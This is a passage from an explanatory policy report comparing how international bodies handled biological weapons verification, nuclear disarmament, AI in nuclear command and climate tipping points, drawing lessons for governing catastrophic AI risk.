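The talks stopped within weeks. On the last day of a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and members suspended the conference for a year. When they met again, they agreed only to hold annual discussions. Biological weapons remained on the agenda, but states no longer negotiated verification.

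Without the consensus rule, the group could have carried on, as some delegates wanted, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). A protocol without the United States would not have covered the world's largest biotechnology industry, but it could still have opened laboratories in other countries to inspection. China, Iran and Pakistan also had complaints about the text, so the talks might have failed anyway. The rule let one country's refusal stop everyone, but the United States refused mainly because it doubted that inspections would work and wanted to protect secrets.

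### The working group created in 2022

Members took up verification again in December 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the convention. Its mandate, as quoted by the United Nations, covers "possible legally-binding measures". The group can only make recommendations, so its mandate is weaker than the 1994 mandate. It must also work by consensus.

The group's seven topics include verification and helping developing countries use biology for peaceful purposes. Members also agreed to work towards two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation. The 2022 deal depended on the promise of cooperation, and delegations have since insisted on treating the two bodies as a pair. Development priorities have helped keep verification on the agenda because states could offer support for one in exchange for the other.

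By December 2024 the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, hoped to hold a special conference in 2025 to set up both bodies early. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reports that Russia stopped the talks on the second-to-last evening, arguing that members had to finish all the other topics first.

By custom, nobody in the open meeting names a state that objected in private. Belgium asked who had objected, and the session closed without an answer, according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024). The yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also mentions only "one State party", so readers of the official record could not tell which government had blocked the conference.

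| State | What it blocked or resisted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001 | The verification protocol | Negotiations ended |
| Iran, 2016 and 2022 | Parts of the review conferences' decisions | Much weaker texts |
| Russia, 2023 to 2025 | Existing arrangements for observers | Three annual meetings with no substantive discussion |
| Russia, December 2024 | A special conference to set up the two new bodies | No conference, and neither body exists yet |
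| United States, 2026 | Verification of more than the core bans, and some wording on legal force | Compromise on most of the wording about scope |

According to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), Iran's objections have mostly been about substance, while Russia has seemed to use procedure to avoid discussing it. In December 2025 Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, but CBW Events could not tell whether it wanted a better text or just to use up time.

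The group has still made progress. Members had agreed on about half of the draft report by the end of 2025 and, counting passages accepted only informally, on 93.5 percent by the end of August 2026. But the remaining passages are among the hardest, and any state can reopen the agreed ones if the whole package fails. On the first day of the August session, delegates in the open meeting rejected several paragraphs they had accepted in private. Some of the deepest disagreements were over exports. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse sales.

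The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish the report. António Guterres urged them to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement.

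Even complete success would leave verification years away. The report would go to a review conference in 2027, which could then set up another group to discuss verification for about 20 days a year. That group would probably report to the following review conference, in 2032. Members could in theory vote at a review conference, but they have never done so.

### How AI entered the talks

On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was surprising because American governments had resisted binding verification since 2001. According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thought the convention's supporters should treat the speech as a political opening, whatever the proposal's technical merits.

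The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the December talks, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post on The Trench by a long-time observer of the convention's meetings. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, where he suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports on biological activities, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again at the end, but did not explain how AI would help with it.

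AI could probably help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose a system scans research papers and trade records for 10,000 laboratories, five of which are secretly working on weapons. If it flags all five and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, inspectors would have about 105 sites to check instead of 10,000, but they would still need permission to enter them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to.

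A shared system might also leak classified information if governments trained it on any. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) notes that a state accused of cheating could reject the finding if nobody could explain how the system had reached it.

By August 2026 AI had also come up as a threat. Meyer opened that month's session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. He argued that the group had to close the gap between such advances and states' ability to prevent misuse. Delegates made so little progress that afternoon that he sent them home early to "think about if they want to be serious".

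Delegates to the convention have therefore discussed AI under an existing agenda item. The proposed science body could make that discussion more regular, since a committee of up to 25 experts would report on new developments. But delegates have argued about whether the committee's reports should require consensus, which might allow one expert to keep a warning out.

### Mirror bacteria

Nobody has ever made a mirror bacterium, so it is a useful test of whether a danger that does not yet exist can reach an international agenda. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

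Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally attack bacteria probably could not infect it. The bacterium might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it.

Thirty-eight scientists described this danger in a December 2024 *Science* article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. They thought such an organism was probably at least a decade away. They argued that nobody should create one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to support the work. Some had previously hoped to build a mirror cell themselves.

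In 2025 the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Experts had brought a hypothetical danger to a UN body within about a year. But the committee's members are independent experts, and its recommendation does not bind governments. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session record no debate on mirror bacteria, and no state appears to have proposed a mandate to negotiate on them.

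The conditions for early action were unusually good, because no company sells mirror bacteria and no army is known to want them. Giving up frontier AI would be a far greater sacrifice. Slow progress on mirror bacteria therefore suggests that diplomats struggle to decide on hypothetical dangers even when there is little organised opposition. But two years is a short time in diplomacy, and governments may reasonably think they can wait.

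Mirror bacteria also reveal a gap in the convention. The ban would apply to mirror bacteria built as a weapon, because it covers germs of any origin. But a laboratory that built them for peaceful research and accidentally let them escape might not have broken the ban. Loss of control of an AI system raises a similar problem, since a developer could cause a catastrophe without intending harm.

### Binding every state without a treaty

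The Security Council acted much faster in 2004. George W. Bush had asked it in September 2003 for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A few months later the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries, which made the proposal more urgent. On 28 April the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540.

Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also secure dangerous materials and control exports. They write the necessary laws themselves, and a committee of the Council reviews their reports. The Council took about seven months to impose these duties, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention's Ad Hoc Group had negotiated for more than six years without producing a treaty.

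Many governments thought the Council was exceeding its powers. India, Pakistan and Iran were among those that raised objections:

- The UN Charter gives the Council responsibility for particular threats to peace, and critics argued that this does not include writing general laws.
- States normally accept new duties by joining a treaty, but here 15 governments decided for all 191 UN members of the time.
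- The permanent members can veto any rule they dislike, and the nuclear powers among them imposed duties on others while keeping their own weapons.

Supporters replied that all UN members had agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and that waiting for a treaty would leave a dangerous gap. The Council also held a public debate before the vote, and Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour despite its doubts. The critics still have a good case on representation, and a government that resents a rule may enforce it badly. Many states have been slow to pass all the laws the resolution requires.

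Resolution 1540 deals with private groups and gives nobody the power to inspect a government's laboratories, so it does not fill the main gap in the convention. This probably made the resolution easier to adopt, since all five permanent members wanted to stop terrorists from getting these weapons.

### What carries over to AI

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires governments to outlaw the making of biological weapons by private groups, whether or not they use AI. It does not mention AI or require anyone to test models for dangerous biological knowledge. The Council could add a testing requirement without a treaty if no permanent member vetoed it. Rules against loss of control would be much harder to pass this way, because they would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China, and both countries have vetoes.

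The American objections to the 2001 protocol apply almost unchanged to frontier AI. Inspections of a data centre could expose secrets, and inspectors might be unable to tell a harmless project from a dangerous one. *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026 by NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. The same is often true of AI models that can help with either medicines or weapons.

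In one respect, AI may be easier to check than biology. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is harder to hide than a small laboratory. But after training, people can copy the model and run it elsewhere, and inspectors would have trouble tracking the copies.

States also have more to lose from limits on AI. Nixon gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty because his government saw little military use for them, but companies and armies both value frontier AI.

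*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the UN is the wrong place to start talks on AI because each additional participant makes agreement harder. Lewis thinks the main powers must first share a fear of the danger and agree that they need to act. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1971, and the treaty opened for signature the following April. But the two powers reached agreement quickly by leaving out inspections, and the convention's members are still discussing whether to add them more than fifty years later.

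## Nuclear weapons: deadlock by consensus and action by vote

Nuclear weapons are the closest older comparison to frontier AI. Nine states have them, most of the nine believe their security depends on them, and nobody can force the strongest states to accept limits. For thirty years, bodies that decide by consensus have agreed on little about nuclear weapons. Majorities in the General Assembly have meanwhile started negotiations on a treaty, set up a scientific panel and passed a resolution on AI, but no nuclear-armed state appears to have given up a weapon as a result.

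### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 under the same consensus rule it has today. It has not completed a treaty since. In 1996 India blocked a ban on nuclear tests, and the ban's supporters took the text to the General Assembly.

The Conference's members have to agree on a programme of work before they can negotiate, and the programme lapses when the yearly session ends in September. A government that wants a treaty therefore has to win every member's consent again each year, and any one member can block negotiations for that year by objecting.

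Most of the argument has been about a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, meaning the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make a bomb explode. The General Assembly asked for this treaty in 1993 without a vote. In 1995 the Conference agreed on a negotiating mandate that left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks, which helped the mandate pass but postponed the main dispute.

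| Period | Who mainly held up the talks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 1998 | India and some other non-aligned states | They wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament as well |
| 1999 to 2003 | China and the United States | China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and the United States refused |
| 2004 to 2008 | The United States | It argued that nobody could reliably verify the treaty |
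| Since 2009 | Pakistan | It argued that the treaty would lock in India's advantage |

Members have twice agreed to negotiate the treaty. In August 1998, three months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, they set up a committee to negotiate it. The committee met for a few weeks before the session ended, and members could not agree to revive it. In May 2009, after Barack Obama reversed the American position on verification, they adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations. Pakistan did not block the programme, but then objected to the schedule and other arrangements for carrying it out. The programme lapsed, and Pakistan has since refused negotiations on the same terms.

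Pakistan has a serious reason to oppose a treaty that bans only new production of fissile material. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell India uranium for its civilian reactors, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Pakistan argued that India could save its own uranium for bombs. If India had enough fissile material for 300 bombs and Pakistan had enough for 200, a ban on new production would make that gap permanent, so Pakistan wants a treaty that covers existing stocks too. Countries that are behind in AI could object to a limit on new training runs for the same reason.

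Other governments may be glad that Pakistan objects. In 1998 Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly told Bill Clinton that Israel would never sign such a treaty, but Israel still let the Conference set up its committee. As long as Pakistan blocks the talks, Israel does not have to refuse in public.

The General Assembly voted in December 2012 and December 2016 to have groups of experts study what the treaty might contain. Pakistan opposed both decisions and took no part in the groups. The Assembly could have started the negotiations itself by majority vote, but it never did. Pakistan is one of the few countries thought to still produce fissile material for weapons, so a treaty without it would achieve much less.

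The Conference still does not appear to have started negotiating any treaty in 2026. It has sometimes set up smaller groups to discuss agenda items, but these have not produced a text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that in December 2025 the Assembly asked the Conference to set up a working group on an arms race in space "as early as possible". The Assembly also called the Conference the "sole multilateral disarmament negotiating forum", although a separate UN conference negotiated the nuclear ban treaty.

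The consensus rule let Pakistan stop the other 64 members of the Conference on Disarmament from starting talks on fissile material. But the rule alone cannot explain the deadlock, because members completed the chemical weapons treaty under the same rule. The Cold War had just ended, and both the United States and Russia wanted that treaty.

### Three failed reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

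The NPT dates from 1968 and recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and the treaty and American promises to defend allies probably both helped limit their spread.

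Members last agreed on a full final document at a review conference in 2010. They have failed three times since.

| Review | What prevented a final document |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States, backed by Britain and Canada, rejected plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
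| 2026 | The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions, and Iran refused to accept it |

On the first day of the four-week 2026 conference, the United States led a long objection to making Iran one of 35 vice-presidents, a mostly ceremonial role. By the end, the main obstacle was paragraph 15 of the draft, which said Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats told the association that American delegates insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran wanted to restore an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

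Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward. He said that because he had not put it forward, no state had blocked it. A researcher who counted only formal objections would therefore find none in 2026, even though two governments had made agreement impossible.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, because a single regional issue deadlocked each of these three conferences. But a shorter draft might not have resolved every dispute. Viet said more than one section had caused difficulties, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

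A dispute over one paragraph can block an entire draft, including passages that few governments oppose. The 2026 review also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). If governments include provisions on catastrophic AI risk in a similar package, a war or a border dispute could block them.

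Viet called a third failure "disastrous" for the treaty. But even without a final document, the treaty remains in force and its members have the same legal duties.

Members had found it easier to agree in 1995, when they had to decide how long to extend the treaty. The treaty required only a majority for that decision, and Canada collected more than 100 co-sponsors for extending it indefinitely. Since the result of a vote was obvious, the president declared the extension adopted without holding one. Opponents could not have stopped it and had little to gain from forcing a vote.

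### How a majority banned nuclear weapons

At the 2010 review, NPT members expressed deep concern about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway then hosted a conference on those consequences in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico held another in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria a third in Vienna that December. Attendance grew from 127 states to 146 and then 158. The five recognised nuclear powers stayed away from the first two meetings, but the United States and Britain went to Vienna.

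Survivors spoke at the conferences, and experts described what a nuclear explosion would do to hospitals, food supplies and the climate. The experts concluded that no country or aid agency could cope with the immediate emergency. This focus on humanitarian harm gave governments without nuclear weapons a stronger claim to a say in the subject, because they have little influence over how nuclear powers deter each other but could face fallout and famine on their own territory.

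The hosts published their own summaries, so no one had to approve the wording. In Vienna, Austria also pledged to work to fill the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and 127 states eventually joined the pledge. Supporters then moved the subject into UN bodies that could vote:

1. In December 2015 the General Assembly created a working group open to all states.
2. In August 2016 the group recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions, after Australia asked for a vote.
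3. In October 2016 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a negotiating mandate by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The full Assembly confirmed it in December.
4. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention.

In IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026), a member of a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons describes how campaigners lobbied for the October 2016 vote. They divided the world's countries among themselves and asked each delegation for a meeting.

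The treaty was finished a little over four years after the first humanitarian conference. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, as did nearly all the allies that rely on American nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the single vote against the treaty.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from making, having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021 and has 75 members, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. None of the members has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

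Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons disreputable, as an earlier treaty did with landmines. Campaigners also say it has led some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make the weapons. The nuclear powers and their allies reply that the treaty does not address the reasons countries want a deterrent and that compliance cannot be verified well enough. In December 2025, 119 states voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty, slightly fewer than had adopted the treaty in 2017.

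The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. Members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They created a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help from governments and other donors. But they put off setting up a trust fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land.

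NPT members had failed to agree on a final document a little over six months earlier. Much of the difference comes from which states took part, because the ban treaty's members already share its main aim. In the line model of the autonomous weapons talks, the consensus agreement became much stronger once the most reluctant state left, but it no longer covered that state.

Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign for the treaty, told reporters that the conference had still affected the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had just widened its compensation law. The timing fits Parke's claim but does not prove it, since victims in both countries had been campaigning for years.

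### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

The UN's last major study of the effects of nuclear war dated from the late 1980s. Since then, scientists had built much better models of how smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new scientific panel, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The full Assembly confirmed the decision on 24 December.

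France, Russia and Britain voted against, China voted in favour, and the United States abstained. Britain argued that nuclear war was well known to be devastating, so another panel would not bring disarmament closer. The effects of the blast and fires are well known, but scientists still disagree about how far temperatures and food production would fall.

In July 2025 António Guterres appointed 21 experts to the panel. They are studying the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, and are due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. Like the Scientific Panel on AI, this panel can describe a danger but has no power to write rules for it.

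### AI in nuclear command and control

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the systems that governments use to command their nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that AI could weaken human oversight, shorten the time for decisions and produce false information, with "serious and catastrophic outcomes" such as an accidental nuclear launch. It demands that humans keep control of nuclear systems that use AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own.

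*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) calls it unsurprising that every nuclear-weapon state voted against the resolution or abstained. But several of these states had already promised much of what the resolution demands. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution mentions both this statement and a similar policy held by France and Britain.

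The resolution goes further than the American and Chinese promise because it demands human control and oversight of the whole system, not only the last step. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If AI handled the warning today, a president could still make the final decision, as the promise requires, but might base it on a convincing false report.

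A nuclear power might therefore oppose the resolution because it wants to use AI for early warning, or because it does not want the General Assembly to tell it how to run its nuclear forces. The United States gave a broader reason for opposing a separate resolution on military AI at the same session, after supporting a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats feared the military AI resolution could lead to "a global governance regime".

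| General Assembly decision | For | Against | Abstained | Position of nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to negotiate a nuclear ban, committee vote, 2016 | 123 | 38 | 16 | Five against, three abstained and North Korea in favour |
| Panel on the effects of nuclear war, committee vote, 2024 | 144 | 3 | 30 | France, Russia and Britain against |
| AI in nuclear command and control, Assembly vote, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Six against, and China abstained |

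The Assembly decided to put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. This formal item is the closest the Assembly has come to one on catastrophic AI risk, but it covers only one route to catastrophe, and the AI involved need not be frontier AI. It also falls under a long-standing item on disarmament, so its supporters did not have to get a new subject onto the agenda.

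States met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI more generally, under the separate resolution. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described this informal exchange as the first such gathering under UN auspices. At a meeting on 4 December, the ban treaty's members also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Neither meeting had a mandate to write rules for the nuclear powers.

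The contrast between the General Assembly and the NPT review conference gives some support to the procedural explanation. The Assembly adopted a text on AI and nuclear weapons over the opposition of six nuclear-armed states, while the NPT conference adopted nothing on the subject less than six months later. But the conference failed mainly because of Iran, so members never found out whether they could have agreed on AI.

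### Why nuclear risk reached agendas so early

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, so delegates to the General Assembly already knew the danger was real. On 24 January 1946 they unanimously adopted the Assembly's first resolution, which created a commission on atomic energy to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons.

Nuclear tests kept the public aware of the danger of nuclear weapons. In March 1954, an American test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as planned. Fallout reached people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died within months. That April, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The following year, the UN General Assembly set up a committee on the effects of radiation. States have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions, so people in many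 countries can still describe how the tests affected them.

Governments also understood the physics. The distance at which a bomb's blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its power. A one-megaton bomb is about 67 times as powerful as the roughly 15-kiloton bomb dropped on Hiroshima, so it would do similar damage out to about four times the distance and over about 16 times the area. Scientists in rival countries could do this calculation and get the same answer.

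No comparable formula exists for loss of control of an AI system, and diplomats had no widely known incident to discuss until the breach at Hugging Face in 2026, which caused no known deaths. Experts have therefore had to explain both how a catastrophe might happen and why anyone should expect one.

The contrast has limits, because physicists can predict the damage from a bomb but not the probability of a nuclear war, which depends on political decisions, accidents and luck. Governments put nuclear weapons on their agendas without a reliable estimate of that probability.

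Early attention did not prevent an arms race either. In 1946, the United States proposed an international atomic authority, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first, and the talks broke down. By 1986, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Visible harm helps explain why states kept discussing the danger, but not whether they would accept limits on their own weapons.

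### Who limited the arsenals

The main limits on arsenals came from talks between Washington and Moscow. In 1972 they agreed to stop adding launchers for long-range missiles. A 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and in 1991 they signed the first of several treaties to cut long-range weapons. The two governments also withdrew thousands of smaller weapons without a treaty. By 2025 the world total had fallen to about 12,000 warheads.

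Two governments could achieve this because they owned nearly all the weapons, and they still hold almost 90 percent of them. The United States and China have about the same share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them could also cover most of the relevant activity. But private companies own much of that computing power, and copies of an AI model are far harder to count than missiles.

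Bilateral limits also depend on both governments continuing to want them. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026.

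## Climate tipping points: accepted science, few decisions

Nuclear weapons reached international agendas early, partly because people had seen what they could do. Climate tipping points are more like catastrophic AI risk, because most of the damage lies in the future and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Unlike AI risk, they have a large scientific literature, a panel whose findings governments approve, and a UN conference that meets every year. Even so, members of the UN climate convention do not appear to have given tipping points their own agenda item, and the convention's main decisions barely mention them.

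### How a coral reef tips

Corals get most of their food from algae that live in their tissue. When the sea stays unusually hot for several weeks, corals expel the algae, turn white and may starve. A badly damaged reef needs about a decade or more to recover. In *Spatial and Temporal Patterns of Mass Bleaching of Corals in the Anthropocene* (2018), Terry Hughes and colleagues found that severe bleaching struck a typical reef once every 25 to 30 years in the early 1980s, but about once every six years by 2016. If heatwaves return before corals can regrow, seaweed takes over and the reef may not recover.

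*Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) puts the threshold for warm-water reefs at between 1 and 1.5°C of global warming, with a central estimate of 1.2°C, and current warming at about 1.35°C. Their work is part of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, which involved 160 scientists in 23 countries, according to ScienceAlert's *Mass coral die-offs confirm first breach of a major climate tipping point*. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, one of the report's partners, announced the finding under the title *World reaches first climate tipping point* (2025). Some coral scientists think this claim goes too far. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland told *The Guardian* that reefs were in decline, but that corals might adapt and some reefs could remain viable even at 2°C.

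Other thresholds are harder to locate. The AMOC, a system of Atlantic currents, carries heat northwards, and its collapse would cool much of Europe and shift tropical rains. *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon* (2025) describes the chance of a near-term collapse as difficult to estimate. Most of the climate models it considers differ even on how strong the circulation is today.

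### How governments approve the science

Scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and its 195 member governments approve the summaries line by line. Delegates and authors meet for about a week to go through the draft, and any delegation can ask for a change. The authors check the new wording against the full report and can refuse anything the evidence does not support. Governments also accept the full report, but without debating each line.

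A government may insist on cautious wording before it approves a sentence, but it cannot easily dismiss the sentence afterwards. Governments do not approve the reports of the Scientific Panel on AI, so they cannot soften the wording, but they can dismiss the reports more easily.

In August 2021 IPCC members approved a statement that abrupt responses and tipping points, such as much faster melting in Antarctica and forest dieback, "cannot be ruled out". They gave the statement high confidence but no probability. Scientists had no reliable probability to offer, so diplomats are not necessarily to blame for the vague wording.

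Switzerland proposed a special IPCC report on tipping points, but in January 2024 governments decided not to add any special reports to the one they had already planned, on cities. They still accept tipping points as a scientific subject. A year later they approved an outline for the IPCC's next main assessment that includes a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points.

Getting the climate convention to act on the science is harder. In October 2018, IPCC members approved a summary warning that 70 to 90 percent of remaining coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99 percent at 2°C. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the convention's members "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. Under consensus, a single objection could block the wording, so members instead welcomed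 the report's "timely completion".

At the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, the climate scientist Johan Rockström alleged a "deliberate effort to tone down and sideline the IPCC", according to Inter Press Service's *COP31* (2026). He accused governments of trying to delay the next assessment until it was too late to inform the convention's next review of progress. Some developing countries say they want more time because a rushed timetable makes it harder for their scientists to take part.

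### What the climate conferences adopted

Each year's climate conference usually tries to agree on an overarching political text, often called a cover decision. These are the relevant words in three recent ones:

| Conference | Status of the main text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Adopted | Need to understand effects on ice and snow better, "including of tipping points" |
| Belém, 2025 | Adopted | No apparent mention of climate tipping points |
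| Antalya, 2026 | Draft of 19 November, never adopted in any version | "increasingly adverse, and in some cases irreversible, impacts and risks" |

The 2022 text asked for more research but required no government to act on tipping points. UN News reported that members in Belém bundled four contentious subjects, including emissions, finance and trade, into one consensus text. António Guterres warned there of "dangerous and irreversible tipping points", according to Balkan Green Energy News' *COP of truth COP 30 Brazil leaves out fossil fuels*, but only in a speech. CETAF's summary of the results, *COP30 delivers landmark results amid unprecedented geopolitical tensions*, mentions "positive tipping points". A positive tipping point occurs when a clean technology such as batteries becomes cheap enough to spread without further help.

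The Antalya wording comes from a draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Its opening section, on the science, does not mention tipping points. The draft would have set up a high-level dialogue on scientific findings about overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C and later falls back. Even this proposal, which only called for talks, failed because members adopted no cover decision.

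There is also little sign that governments had asked for more. The COP31 presidency consulted them on 10 and 11 November and listed what they wanted in the text. Its *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026) includes overshoot, glacial collapse and "catastrophic climate impacts", but not tipping points. The summary may have left out a minor request, but if nobody pressed for tipping points, the consensus rule was not the immediate reason they were missing.

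The rule mattered more for fossil fuels, the main cause of the danger. The presidency cut its draft from 144 paragraphs to 80 and removed every mention of fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *NEW: Second draft ‘cover decision’ at COP31* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries then rejected the final text. PBS News' *Experts say failed climate talks could worsen inequality, but progress not stalled* (2026) counted dozens of objectors, some of whom wanted more money for poorer countries.

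In Antalya, many of the blocking states therefore wanted a stronger text. That same week, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons accepted a weak mandate because their talks would otherwise have ended. Climate negotiators could refuse a weak text without ending their talks, because their conference will meet again next year regardless.

A vote might not have changed the result. Librizzi and Pulgar-Vidal (2026) write in *Climate Negotiations Need a Floor for Progress* that 126 members backed language on moving away from fossil fuels. A two-thirds majority would take 132 votes if every country voted, though fewer if some abstained. Support may also have been weaker than that count suggests, since Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that most developing-country groups did not support including a roadmap on fossil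 fuels. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for the collapse, and their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

### The governance gap

Manjana Milkoreit, a social scientist at the University of Oslo, studies why institutions deal badly with tipping points. In *Governance for Earth System Tipping Points* (2024), she and her colleagues argue that existing institutions were not designed for this kind of risk, and that governments should make prevention their central aim.

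Most climate policy treats harm as gradual, so a country that misses a target can try to catch up later. Catching up does not restore a system that has already tipped. Suppose warming reaches 1.9°C and then falls to 1.5°C by 2100. Governments could say they had met the 1.5°C goal, but the reefs, and perhaps parts of an ice sheet, would still be lost.

Different systems also need different kinds of protection. Deforestation makes the Amazon more vulnerable to warming, so Brazil and its neighbours could reduce that danger by protecting the forest, but they can do little about the Greenland ice sheet. No international body is responsible for working out what each system needs and who should provide it.

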